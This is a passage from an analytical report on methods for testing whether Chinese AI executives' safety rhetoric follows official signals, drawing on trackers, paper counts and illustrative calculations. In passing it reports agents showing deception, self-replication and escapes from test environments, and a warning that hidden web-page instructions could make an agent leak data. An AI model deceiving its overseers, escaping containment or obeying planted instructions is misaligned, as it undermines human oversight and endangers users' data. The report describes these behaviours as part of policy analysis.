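In an April 2024 article, Baidu's security team treated red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, mainly as a matter of content security. The article cited Chinese regulations and standards, although it also described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for biological misuse. Its wording is closer to official language than that of Tencent's chapter, but the rules Baidu must follow explain this better than any leader's speech does.

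### Executives before the 2024 plenum

Some of the most alarming remarks by Chinese executives came a month before the Third Plenum of July 2024. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI describes a June conference at which the heads of four model developers discussed safety. Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs, and Moonshot's chief executive mentioned that a model might have its own intentions.

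These remarks can't have been a response to the plenum, but they could have been a late response to Li's Davos remark about a "red line", which Concordia AI summarised as being about avoiding existential risks. However, Li had spoken five months earlier, and Zhipu had since signed the international safety commitments in Seoul in May, which its chief executive brought up on the day. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang cited nuclear governance as a model for AI later, in January 2025. The comparison was common abroad, so the timing isn't evidence that Baichuan influenced him.

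Concordia AI concluded that company leaders "increasingly acknowledged" frontier risks in 2024. The evidence for an increase is thin. The review's examples of leaders' remarks all come from one conference, hosted by the Beijing Academy of AI, which has long been interested in safety, and the review has no comparable examples from 2023. The examples do show that Chinese chief executives could talk about extinction in public before the Central Committee had addressed the subject.

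The review also includes a count of forums at three government-backed conferences, which is closer to a time series. Concordia AI classified the forums by keywords in their titles, such as "safety", "governance", "law" and "ethics".

| Conference | Safety or governance forums, 2023 | Same, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Conference | 10 of 133 | 15 of 107 |
| World Internet Conference, AI forums only | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
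| Zhongguancun Forum, AI forums only | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 |

At the World AI Conference, the share rose from 7.5% to 14%. If the forums were random draws, chance would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time. The 2024 conference took place in early July, before the plenum, so the plenum can't have caused the rise.

Anyone with the programmes can repeat this count, which is its main advantage. But the organisers chose the titles, and central ministries co-organise all three conferences, so the count measures official attention at least as much as company attention. It also gives a session on AI and copyright law the same weight as one on loss of control.

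### Enforcement and attention in 2025

The 2025 edition covered enforcement as well as policy texts. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how an international AI treaty might fail in China, uses its reading of that edition to support an argument about political influence on regulators. It cites the edition's account of enforcement by the CAC (the internet regulator) and the Ministry of Science and Technology. If enforcement changes when political priorities do, companies may change their language without any new public text, and a study that relied only on published signals would miss the cause.

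Concordia AI's newsletters from 2025 contain conflicting evidence about official attention to AI risks. They report that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned in a plenary session at the World AI Conference that July about AI's misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four months later, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Concordia AI also reported that CAICT tested coding models in the same period and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. An executive who followed CAICT closely would probably have talked about cyberattacks.

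### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI's most systematic data cover research papers. For the May 2024 edition, it collected frontier safety papers with substantial Chinese authorship, starting from April 2023. It excluded work on smaller models to keep the set clearly defined, but this removed many relevant papers. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

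| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | 13 |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| All of 2024 | 18 | 24 by December |
| June 2025 | About 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

Concordia AI's count of research groups fell from 13 to 11 while the number of papers more than doubled. The count fell because Concordia AI had raised its standard, requiring each group to have a senior researcher with at least three frontier safety papers. It removed five groups, merged two and added four. Interest was growing, but the new definition made it appear to shrink. A count of executives' remarks would be misleading in the same way if the definition of a risk remark changed between editions.

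Papers are also a slow indicator because research takes months. The publication rate stayed fairly steady through 2024, with no obvious jump after the July plenum, and Concordia AI suggested that interest was levelling off after the surge that followed ChatGPT. The June 2025 figure was twice the 2024 average. That could be a delayed response to the plenum, but a single month is weak evidence because conference deadlines can make some months unusually busy.

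The counts are also not adjusted for the total volume of Chinese AI research, so the 58% rise between June 2025 and April 2026 may only reflect growth in that total.

Even a rising share would be weak evidence about executives, because 20 of the 28 key groups in the 2026 edition were at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-authored about one paper in ten. Grants also expose academics to official influence. By spring 2024 the National Natural Science Foundation, a state funding body, was accepting applications for its first projects on value alignment. A professor might start writing about alignment because money became available, which is a different process from a founder changing a speech.

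### The 2026 edition as a baseline

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition and an interactive companion website on July 14, three days before Xi spoke in Shanghai, so it chose its examples without knowing what he would say.

The edition is most useful for showing that a company leader had discussed a risk before the speech. If it quotes a leader on loss of control, that leader's use of the term in August is not a new response to the speech. But a leader missing from the edition may have discussed the risk several times without Concordia AI choosing to include it.

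It can serve as a baseline only for the July 17 speech, because the executives it quotes could already have been responding to the January study session, Li's June speech or Xi's July 8 warning. Researchers should also save a dated copy of the website, because later updates could add statements made after the speech to the "before" record.

Concordia AI also published more on its newsletter site after the speech than before it, with three posts in the 56 days before July 17 and five in the 56 days from that date. The extra posts alone could raise the number of remarks it reports.

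A separate project, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, tests models instead of collecting statements. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. These tests would be a good check on executives' words. If executives talked more about control while their models' results stayed flat, the new language would seem less likely to reflect a change in practice. But Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, two days after the speech. If the new version changed the tests or the scoring, scores from before and after the speech are not directly comparable.

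### Concordia AI's ties to the industry

In the May 2024 edition, Concordia AI disclosed that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said these financial relationships were unrelated to the report and that it had no funding from or affiliation with any government or political group. It didn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether any of them appear in the chapter on company practice.

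The fees are unlikely to have affected the paper counts, which others can check against Concordia AI's public database. They could more easily have influenced the choice of executive remarks and company practices, where a friendly selection would be hard to detect. Nick Corvino, whose ChinaTalk essay EconoTimes cites, argues that China offers independent safety researchers little philanthropic money and that commercial safety providers depend on paying customers. Concordia AI may therefore have few other ways to fund itself.

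Its other roles matter more for testing whether executives' language followed official signals. Concordia AI advises on policy, runs safety forums and served as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, which later published the safety commitments of December 2024. According to AI Frontiers, it worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025 on a strategy for reducing frontier risks, which the laboratory published with test results. These roles give Concordia AI better access than most outsiders have, but they also mean that officials and executives may share a phrase because both heard it from Concordia AI. The researcher should mark statements made at its events, as with other conference speeches.

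### What other trackers measure

Other trackers examine company practice more directly. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 releases had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, nine of them by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no matching result. Companies may have run tests without publishing them.

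Every release in this dataset has a date, so the data could be turned into a time series of company actions. But the published total can't show whether disclosure rose after any one signal, because it covers almost six years and all thirteen signals. Even with the dates, nine results published by launch would be too few to test each signal separately.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six domains, including risk assessment. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral, and called inadequate safety a global problem rather than a regional one. The SemiAnalysis figures include no American comparison, so what they show may not be specific to China.

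The institute repeats its index, so readers can follow a company over time, though grades are better for this than ranks. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between editions, but a company can fall that far without changing anything if its competitors improve. DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026, five months after Xi's speech and about five months after the index gave it a failing grade, so either may have prompted the policy.

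Observers at the 2026 World AI Conference reported on attitudes, which grades and counts don't measure. Alvin Wang Graylin wrote for Asia Society that laboratories followed government rules and already found them burdensome, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Concordia AI explains that the rules require developers to give regulators access to a model before launch and to get approval from both provincial and national authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI systems had registered under these rules.

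Several of the people Graylin met argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories short of it are more likely to cut corners. They may well be right that a shortage has this effect, but Chinese developers would like more computing power anyway, so the argument also shows how executives can use safety language for commercial purposes with a foreign visitor.

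Paul Triolo, in the same Asia Society collection, saw a major evolution in thinking about safety since the 2025 conference. He described a growing network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies, and quoted a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me". Triolo was mostly describing specialist institutions, while Graylin was describing commercial developers, so both can be right. The safety community may have grown quickly while the companies' priorities barely changed.

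Neither account can show a response to Xi's speech, since both describe the days around it. They are more useful as another baseline, with the caution that the companies' representatives were talking to foreigners. In Graylin's account, for example, laboratory leaders told visitors that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, yet the press reported that officials had met technology companies about restricting foreign access. Graylin suggests that the laboratories didn't know about the plans, that officials disagreed, or that the planned restrictions were narrower than a general closure.

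By December 1, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, judged that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue. Compared with Graylin's account from July, this suggests that the industry's attitude may have changed in less than five months. The safety measures at Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance make that more plausible. But the comparison is much weaker evidence than two interviews with the same executives would be, because the two writers met different people and asked different questions.

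The trackers mostly agree that Chinese companies disclose little about their safety work, but they agree less about what the companies' promises mean. Concordia AI noted that the December 2024 commitments were in line with international priorities on frontier safety research. China Media Project was more sceptical, arguing that the Party's long-term political goals seriously constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. Both were interpreting the same text, so repeating either judgment every year would not measure a change in executives' language, which would still require coding the passages.

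### Building a series from the newsletter

| Tracker | Main measure | Repeated? | Executives' remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI's editions | Papers and research groups | Four editions | Selected examples |
| Concordia AI's newsletter | No fixed measure | Since 2023, irregularly | Selected examples |
| Concordia AI's risk monitor | Models' test results | Quarterly | None |
| SemiAnalysis | Releases with safety results | One total | None |
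| Future of Life Institute | Grades for company practice | Yes | Not measured over time |
| Asia Society's observers | Conversations and presentations | Different contributors each year | Mostly unnamed |

The newsletter is the best starting point for tracking executives' language over time, because it goes back to 2023 and gives dates. It can also fill in missing policy signals. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes official warnings in March 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's nickname, which topped a million views on the social network RedNote. When Zhou Hongyi promoted security agents in April, these warnings were a more recent and more specific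 prompt than Xi's January remarks.

The newsletter's schedule has varied too much for counts of remarks per issue to be comparable. Concordia AI described it as fortnightly in May 2024. Issue 19 covered January to March 2025 because work on the French AI summit and other projects had delayed it. Concordia AI planned to return to a monthly schedule after that. In September and October 2026, it published four numbered briefs in seven weeks.

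Even a regular newsletter would be biased towards novelty. It would probably cover the first chief executive to warn about loss of control, but might skip the twentieth. As such warnings became common, it could report a smaller share of them and hide the increase.

A researcher can estimate how much the newsletter misses by searching for remarks independently and counting the overlap:

estimated total = remarks in the newsletter × remarks in the independent search ÷ remarks in both

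In an invented example, the newsletter reports 12 executive remarks on AI risk in the six months before a signal. An independent search finds 20, and 6 appear in both, so the estimated total is 12 × 20 ÷ 6 = 40. In the six months after the signal, the newsletter reports 24, the search again finds 20, and 12 appear in both, so the estimated total is still 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40. The newsletter's count doubled because its coverage rose from 30% to 60% of all remarks, while executives spoke about risk as often as before.

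The formula assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make a remark more likely to appear in the other. Famous remarks tend to appear in both, which makes the estimated total too low. The researcher can reduce this error by estimating the totals for prominent and obscure speakers separately, but with so few remarks each estimate would be very uncertain.

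## Other explanations and how to test them

Even with a well-chosen comparison group, a change in executives' language can have several explanations. Officials and executives may have reacted to the same events, or officials may have borrowed their words from scientists and companies. Organisers and editors may have changed whose words reached the public. Talking about safety may also have been good for business. These explanations can overlap, but each predicts something that we would not expect if executives were only tracking official signals.

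### Common cause

A new model, an accident or a foreign argument can alarm officials and executives at the same time. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, an official at the CAC, said that models escaping from companies' test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", according to AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Wang didn't say whether the companies were American or Chinese. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. On September 13, China's minister of state security warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Framework 3.0 came out on September 14.

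The foreign debate explains why Eric Xu was discussing risk on September 17, because a journalist had asked him about the American calls to slow down. His answer also came after three official signals in 17 days, so the dates alone would suggest that he was following them.

Kai-Fu Lee's change of subject in 2023 also has more than one possible cause. Lee had mostly discussed problems such as deepfakes and bias, but in late November he proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers work on safety, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). Xi had launched his governance initiative about six weeks earlier, and the Bletchley summit was at the start of November. That month, Chinese academics also signed an international call to spend a third of AI research funding on safety. The international debate is the more likely source, because Lee's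 proposal to devote a fixed share to safety is closer to that call than to Xi's initiative.

If a common cause explains the change, companies outside China should change their language over the same period. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual filings by American companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found a similar rise in the annual reports of British listed companies, from 9.8% in 2023 to 41.2% in 2025. The Third Plenum of July 2024 can't have had much influence on British boards, so finding the same increase in Chinese reports wouldn't be enough to show that the plenum caused it.

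Most of these companies don't develop AI, so they are only a rough guide to what AI executives would have said. The American companies also received official signals, because their securities regulator repeatedly warned them about misleading AI claims. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite studies in which companies expanded their cybersecurity disclosures after the regulator issued guidance. If American companies follow their regulator too, subtracting their increase from the Chinese one will understate Beijing's influence.

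A more direct test is to list incidents as carefully as official signals and compare periods that had only incidents, only signals, both or neither. The table uses invented figures for the share of executives' statements that mention loss of control.

| | No official signal | Official signal |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 10% | 12% |
| Incident | 22% | 24% |

Here an incident adds 12 points whether or not officials speak, while a signal adds only two. That would favour a common cause, since the gap between the columns would be larger if executives were tracking official signals. But officials often speak because of an incident, as Wang did, so periods with a signal but no incident may be rare. Plenums are the best place to look for such periods because they follow a political calendar.

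Executives may also learn of a foreign incident from an official warning, in which case both explanations are partly true. Their wording can suggest which source they relied on. An executive who repeats "extreme loss-of-control risks" has probably heard Wang's remark, while one who explains how the agents got out has more likely read the incident reports.

### Reverse influence

Scientists and companies may supply the words that officials later use. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this process, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. It covers the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries.

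One account traces the association to a small group of scientists who began worrying about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. International statements and the Bletchley summit made the subject more respectable, and the new British and American institutes gave the group a model to copy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety oversight system, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the official institute. The association that launched in Paris in February 2025 was a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between them.

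The next table compares some of the experts' language with official language. It also includes two earlier remarks, by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua scientist.

| Date | Scientists and advisers | Party and state |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fu's principles: AI should be safe and controllable | |
| 2021 | A committee chaired by Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, calls for AI always to be under human control | The committee advises the science ministry |
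| 2022 | Zhang: "we have already lost control" of machines | |
| Oct 2023 | | Xi's initiative: "always under human control" |
| Feb 2025 | CnAISDA calls for early warning (预警) of catastrophic risks | |
| Apr 2025 | | Politburo session: risk warning (风险预警) |

The 2021 entry is the strongest evidence that experts influenced official wording, because Xi's initiative used nearly the same phrase two years later. But the committee worked for a ministry, so its text was already a weak official signal, and an executive who used the phrase in 2022 could have been following that signal. The February 2025 match is much weaker evidence because 预警 ("early warning") is a common word in Chinese emergency planning.

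Singer and colleagues suggest that the association may be influencing the leadership's thinking, but they also believe the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. The scientists may therefore have been useful to Chinese leaders without changing their minds. The account also contains little about private companies. The association brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry, so the account is better evidence of scientists' influence than of executives'.

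A researcher should test for reverse influence by finding the earliest use of each official phrase in company papers, comments on draft rules and proposals for standards. A company that used a phrase first was not copying the published signal, though it may have seen a draft. Other companies could still have copied the phrase after publication, so the researcher should examine companies that helped draft the text separately from the rest. China Media Project found, for example, that 10 pledge signatories had contributed to the CAC's standards. Reverse influence predicts early use among the drafters, while tracking predicts later adoption by the other companies.

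This test needs exact dates, and sources disagree about some of them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI together as signatories of the May 2024 Seoul commitments. According to Singer and colleagues, only Zhipu signed then, and the other two joined around the Paris summit in February 2025. Their account is more specific and probably right. If so, MiniMax and 01.AI signed after both the Third Plenum and the first safety framework, and only Zhipu signed before those signals.

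### Selection

Risk language can become more common in the public record even if no executive changes what they say. Suppose that eight of ten conference speakers mention AI risk in 5% of their remarks and the other two do so in 50%, for an average of 14%. If next year's organisers invite five of each kind, the average rises to 27.5%.

Company interests can affect who speaks. Zhipu and Tsinghua co-hosted the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, where Zhipu's founder gave a keynote. ChinaTalk reports that the transcript came from a technology influencer's account. People who compile statements also choose which ones to include. MIRI, an American AI safety organisation, assembled its collection of Chinese statements to demonstrate a desire to coordinate on AI, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common such views are.

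Editors can add the term a study is counting to an executive's remarks. In the version of Eric Xu's September answer that IT之家 reproduced from Huawei, Xu said it was necessary "at least" (至少) to ensure that AI does good rather than evil. The next day, 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) changed this to "the most basic bottom line" (最基础的底线). A search for 底线 ("bottom line") would find the rewrite and make it look as though Xu had borrowed Xi's term.

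Following the same people across different venues is the best test, because tracking predicts more risk language in interviews and at company events too, not only at state-backed conferences. For the whole sample, the researcher can divide the change into two parts:

total change = change within speakers + change in the mix of speakers

In the conference example, the first part is zero and the second is 13.5 points. Officials may still have caused that change by asking organisers to invite more worried speakers. That would be influence over public debate, but not tracking, because no executive's language changed.

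### Commercial motive

Safety talk can reassure foreign customers, attract investors and help a company win regulatory approval. If sales are the main reason for it, it should cluster around product launches, share listings and foreign contracts rather than official signals. Companies can also have legal reasons to mention danger when they list shares. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic warned investors of "existential" dangers in its share prospectus. If a Chinese developer wrote something similar in a Hong Kong listing document, its lawyers may have been following the American example.

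Business interests can also make executives play down risk. On September 15, 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that AI needed no new safety laws and that safety and speed did not conflict. Two days later, Xu said he wanted Chinese developers to move faster. Both men's companies sell AI chips and would lose business in a slowdown. That motive explains Xu's answer about as well as the official line does. However, Reuters reports that Xu also said Huawei couldn't make enough AI computing equipment to meet domestic demand. He therefore had little immediate need to encourage more demand.

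Comparing the Chinese and English versions of a company's text can show which audience the safety language is for. CnAISDA, though an association rather than a company, is a good example. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. In the English version of the document it presented in Paris, CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, it calls for warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. Both versions name these risks, so the association did not hide its concern from Chinese readers, though it made a more specific promise in English.

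For a company, the researcher should find out whether the Chinese or English version came first, because a translator may have introduced small differences. A safety section that appears only in English would be much better evidence of a commercial motive, especially if foreign customers had asked for it.

This comparison doesn't work well when the audience is a Chinese regulator, because an executive who adopts official wording to get a model approved is both acting on a commercial motive and following the policy signal. The two explanations are alternatives only if the executive would have used the same words without the signal.

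### Why silence is ambiguous

An executive who never mentions loss of control may be cautious, uninterested or missing from the record. Jeff Ding, a political scientist quoted by Sixth Tone, suggests that people in industry may worry that discussing safety would reveal their models' capabilities. Executives may also discuss the risk in words that the search doesn't cover. Zilan Qian, a researcher cited by Thorbecke, argues that Westerners underestimate Chinese progress towards self-improving AI partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

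The Reuters investigation shows that a company's silence when reporters ask about risk can be misleading. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu did not respond to its questions about deceptive agents, but the first three have said elsewhere that they regularly test their systems, and Zhipu welcomed scrutiny after an earlier security incident. Reuters also identified at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents, many of them Chinese-built, showed behaviour such as deception or self-replication, so information about the risk was available even when company leaders weren't discussing it.

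No evidence was found that agents using Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that incidents might not be publicly reported. An executive may not mention incidents because none happened or because the company kept them quiet.

An executive's silence about a risk is easier to interpret if the researcher knows what the executive was asked. If a journalist asks about loss of control of AI and the executive changes the subject, that is more informative than silence in an interview where nobody raised it. The researcher should code these cases separately, but should not assume that an executive who evades the question fears Beijing.

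### Beyond public words

Chinese experts generally avoid stating beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, but have considerable freedom when top leaders have not settled on a position, according to Logogram. The same may be true of executives. If so, a warning about loss of control is stronger evidence of its speaker's beliefs if it came before Xi publicly endorsed the concern.

An invented example shows how much an official endorsement can weaken a warning as evidence of belief. Suppose half of all executives fear losing control of AI. Before the endorsement, 30% of those who fear it say so, as do 5% of those who don't. The chance that an executive who gives the warning believes it is then 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. After the endorsement, 90% of the first group and 80% of the second give the warning, and the chance falls to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.80), or 53%, barely above the 50% for executives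 overall.

More public statements wouldn't solve this problem, but other kinds of evidence can narrow the possibilities.

| Evidence | What it can add | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons and dates that never became public | People may exaggerate their influence or foresight |
| Private dialogues | Less guarded views | Organisers choose the participants, and foreigners may be present |
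| Spending | Willingness to give up money | Companies define "safety" broadly and seldom publish accounts |
| Staffing | A commitment that lasts beyond a speech | Job titles may hide compliance work |
| Release decisions | Willingness to delay or restrict a product | Officials or competitors may have forced the decision |

Leaders whose public warnings sound alike can differ in the resources they commit to safety. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, has called for investing as much in responding to AI risks as in developing the technology, but Logogram notes that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, has also called for a balance, and he supports one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. Neither man runs a private AI company, but a researcher could make the same comparison for executives. For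 Lee, an easy check based on his own proposal is whether a fifth of the researchers at his company, 01.AI, worked on safety.

A low figure would not prove that Lee was insincere. Fu Jie, a safety researcher in Hong Kong, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he couldn't find enough funding, especially from industry. A shortage of computing power may also limit testing, as Asia Society's observers heard in 2026.

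Release decisions can also be hard to attribute. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites reports that government agencies discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. If one of these companies stopped publishing weights, it might be responding to a government request rather than acting on a belief that the model was dangerous. The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a decision that hurt the company's business and was made before any official pressure, with internal records or several independent interviews to explain it.

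### What a small sample can hide

China has so few leading AI developers that one company's behaviour can look like a national pattern. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments had failed to publish the promised safety framework, including all three Chinese signatories. If those failures had been distributed at random, the chance of all three Chinese companies being among them would have been 4.9%. That seems to just pass the usual 5% threshold, but nobody would be making the calculation if one of the three had published a framework. All three were also start-ups, so their size may matter more than their nationality.

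The companies may not be independent observations. WireScreen (2026), a business-data company, found that Tencent had invested in all five of the start-ups leading China's AI boom, and Alibaba in three. Shared investors could spread the same language among companies without any official signal. But these investors may have limited influence, because founders firmly control at least three of the five start-ups. Liang Wenfeng, for example, holds 81.6% of DeepSeek's main company.

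A null result would be just as hard to interpret. If none of 12 companies repeated a phrase after a signal, the true rate of repetition could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. The researcher should publish that range instead of concluding that the signal had no effect.

Single cases, such as Zhipu's delay of its GLM-5.3 weights, are hard to interpret because too many explanations fit them. Finding out which explanation was right would require evidence from inside Zhipu, not a larger set of speeches.

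### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who is free to choose the search terms, speakers, event windows and main measure could find support for almost any explanation. To prevent this, the researcher should record these choices in a public registry before collecting the statements. The plan should also specify which results would count against tracking, such as an equally large rise in AI risk language among American executives.

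Reasonable people would still make different choices, so the researcher should publish the results for each reasonable option. The table lists five decisions that arise with executives' statements.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | September 2024, January 2026 or July 2026 | 3 |
| Window on each side | 30, 60 or 180 days | 3 |
| Comparison group | American AI executives or Chinese executives in other industries | 2 |
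| Measure of change | Percentage points or proportions | 2 |
| Conference statements | Included or excluded | 2 |

These choices produce 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 versions of the analysis. Even if the signals had no effect, about three or four versions would be expected to pass a 5% threshold by chance. The researcher should name one version as the main test in advance and show all 72 estimates in order of size. The versions share most of their data, so even 60 positive results would not be independent confirmations. The researcher should still tell readers if the estimate is positive only with a 30-day window.

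Definitions can affect results even more than dates. In the British reports for 2025, Jaworski and Sutton found that 65.5% mentioned AI, 41.2% mentioned it as a risk, and only 4.3% had risk disclosures that they classified as substantive. Their language model also agreed less with human labels when the categories were finer. Average agreement, measured as the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose, was 0.73 for broad types of mention but 0.33 for ten categories of risk. A study of Chinese executives should therefore report results for any mention of AI risk alongside those for loss of control, which coders will find harder to identify.

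Registration is less convincing for past signals, because anyone who follows Chinese AI already knows some of what executives said after Xi's July speech. Future signals offer a better test, and a researcher could register a plan now for the World AI Conference and the TC260 framework expected in 2027. The plan couldn't list the official phrases until the texts come out, but it could specify how to choose them.
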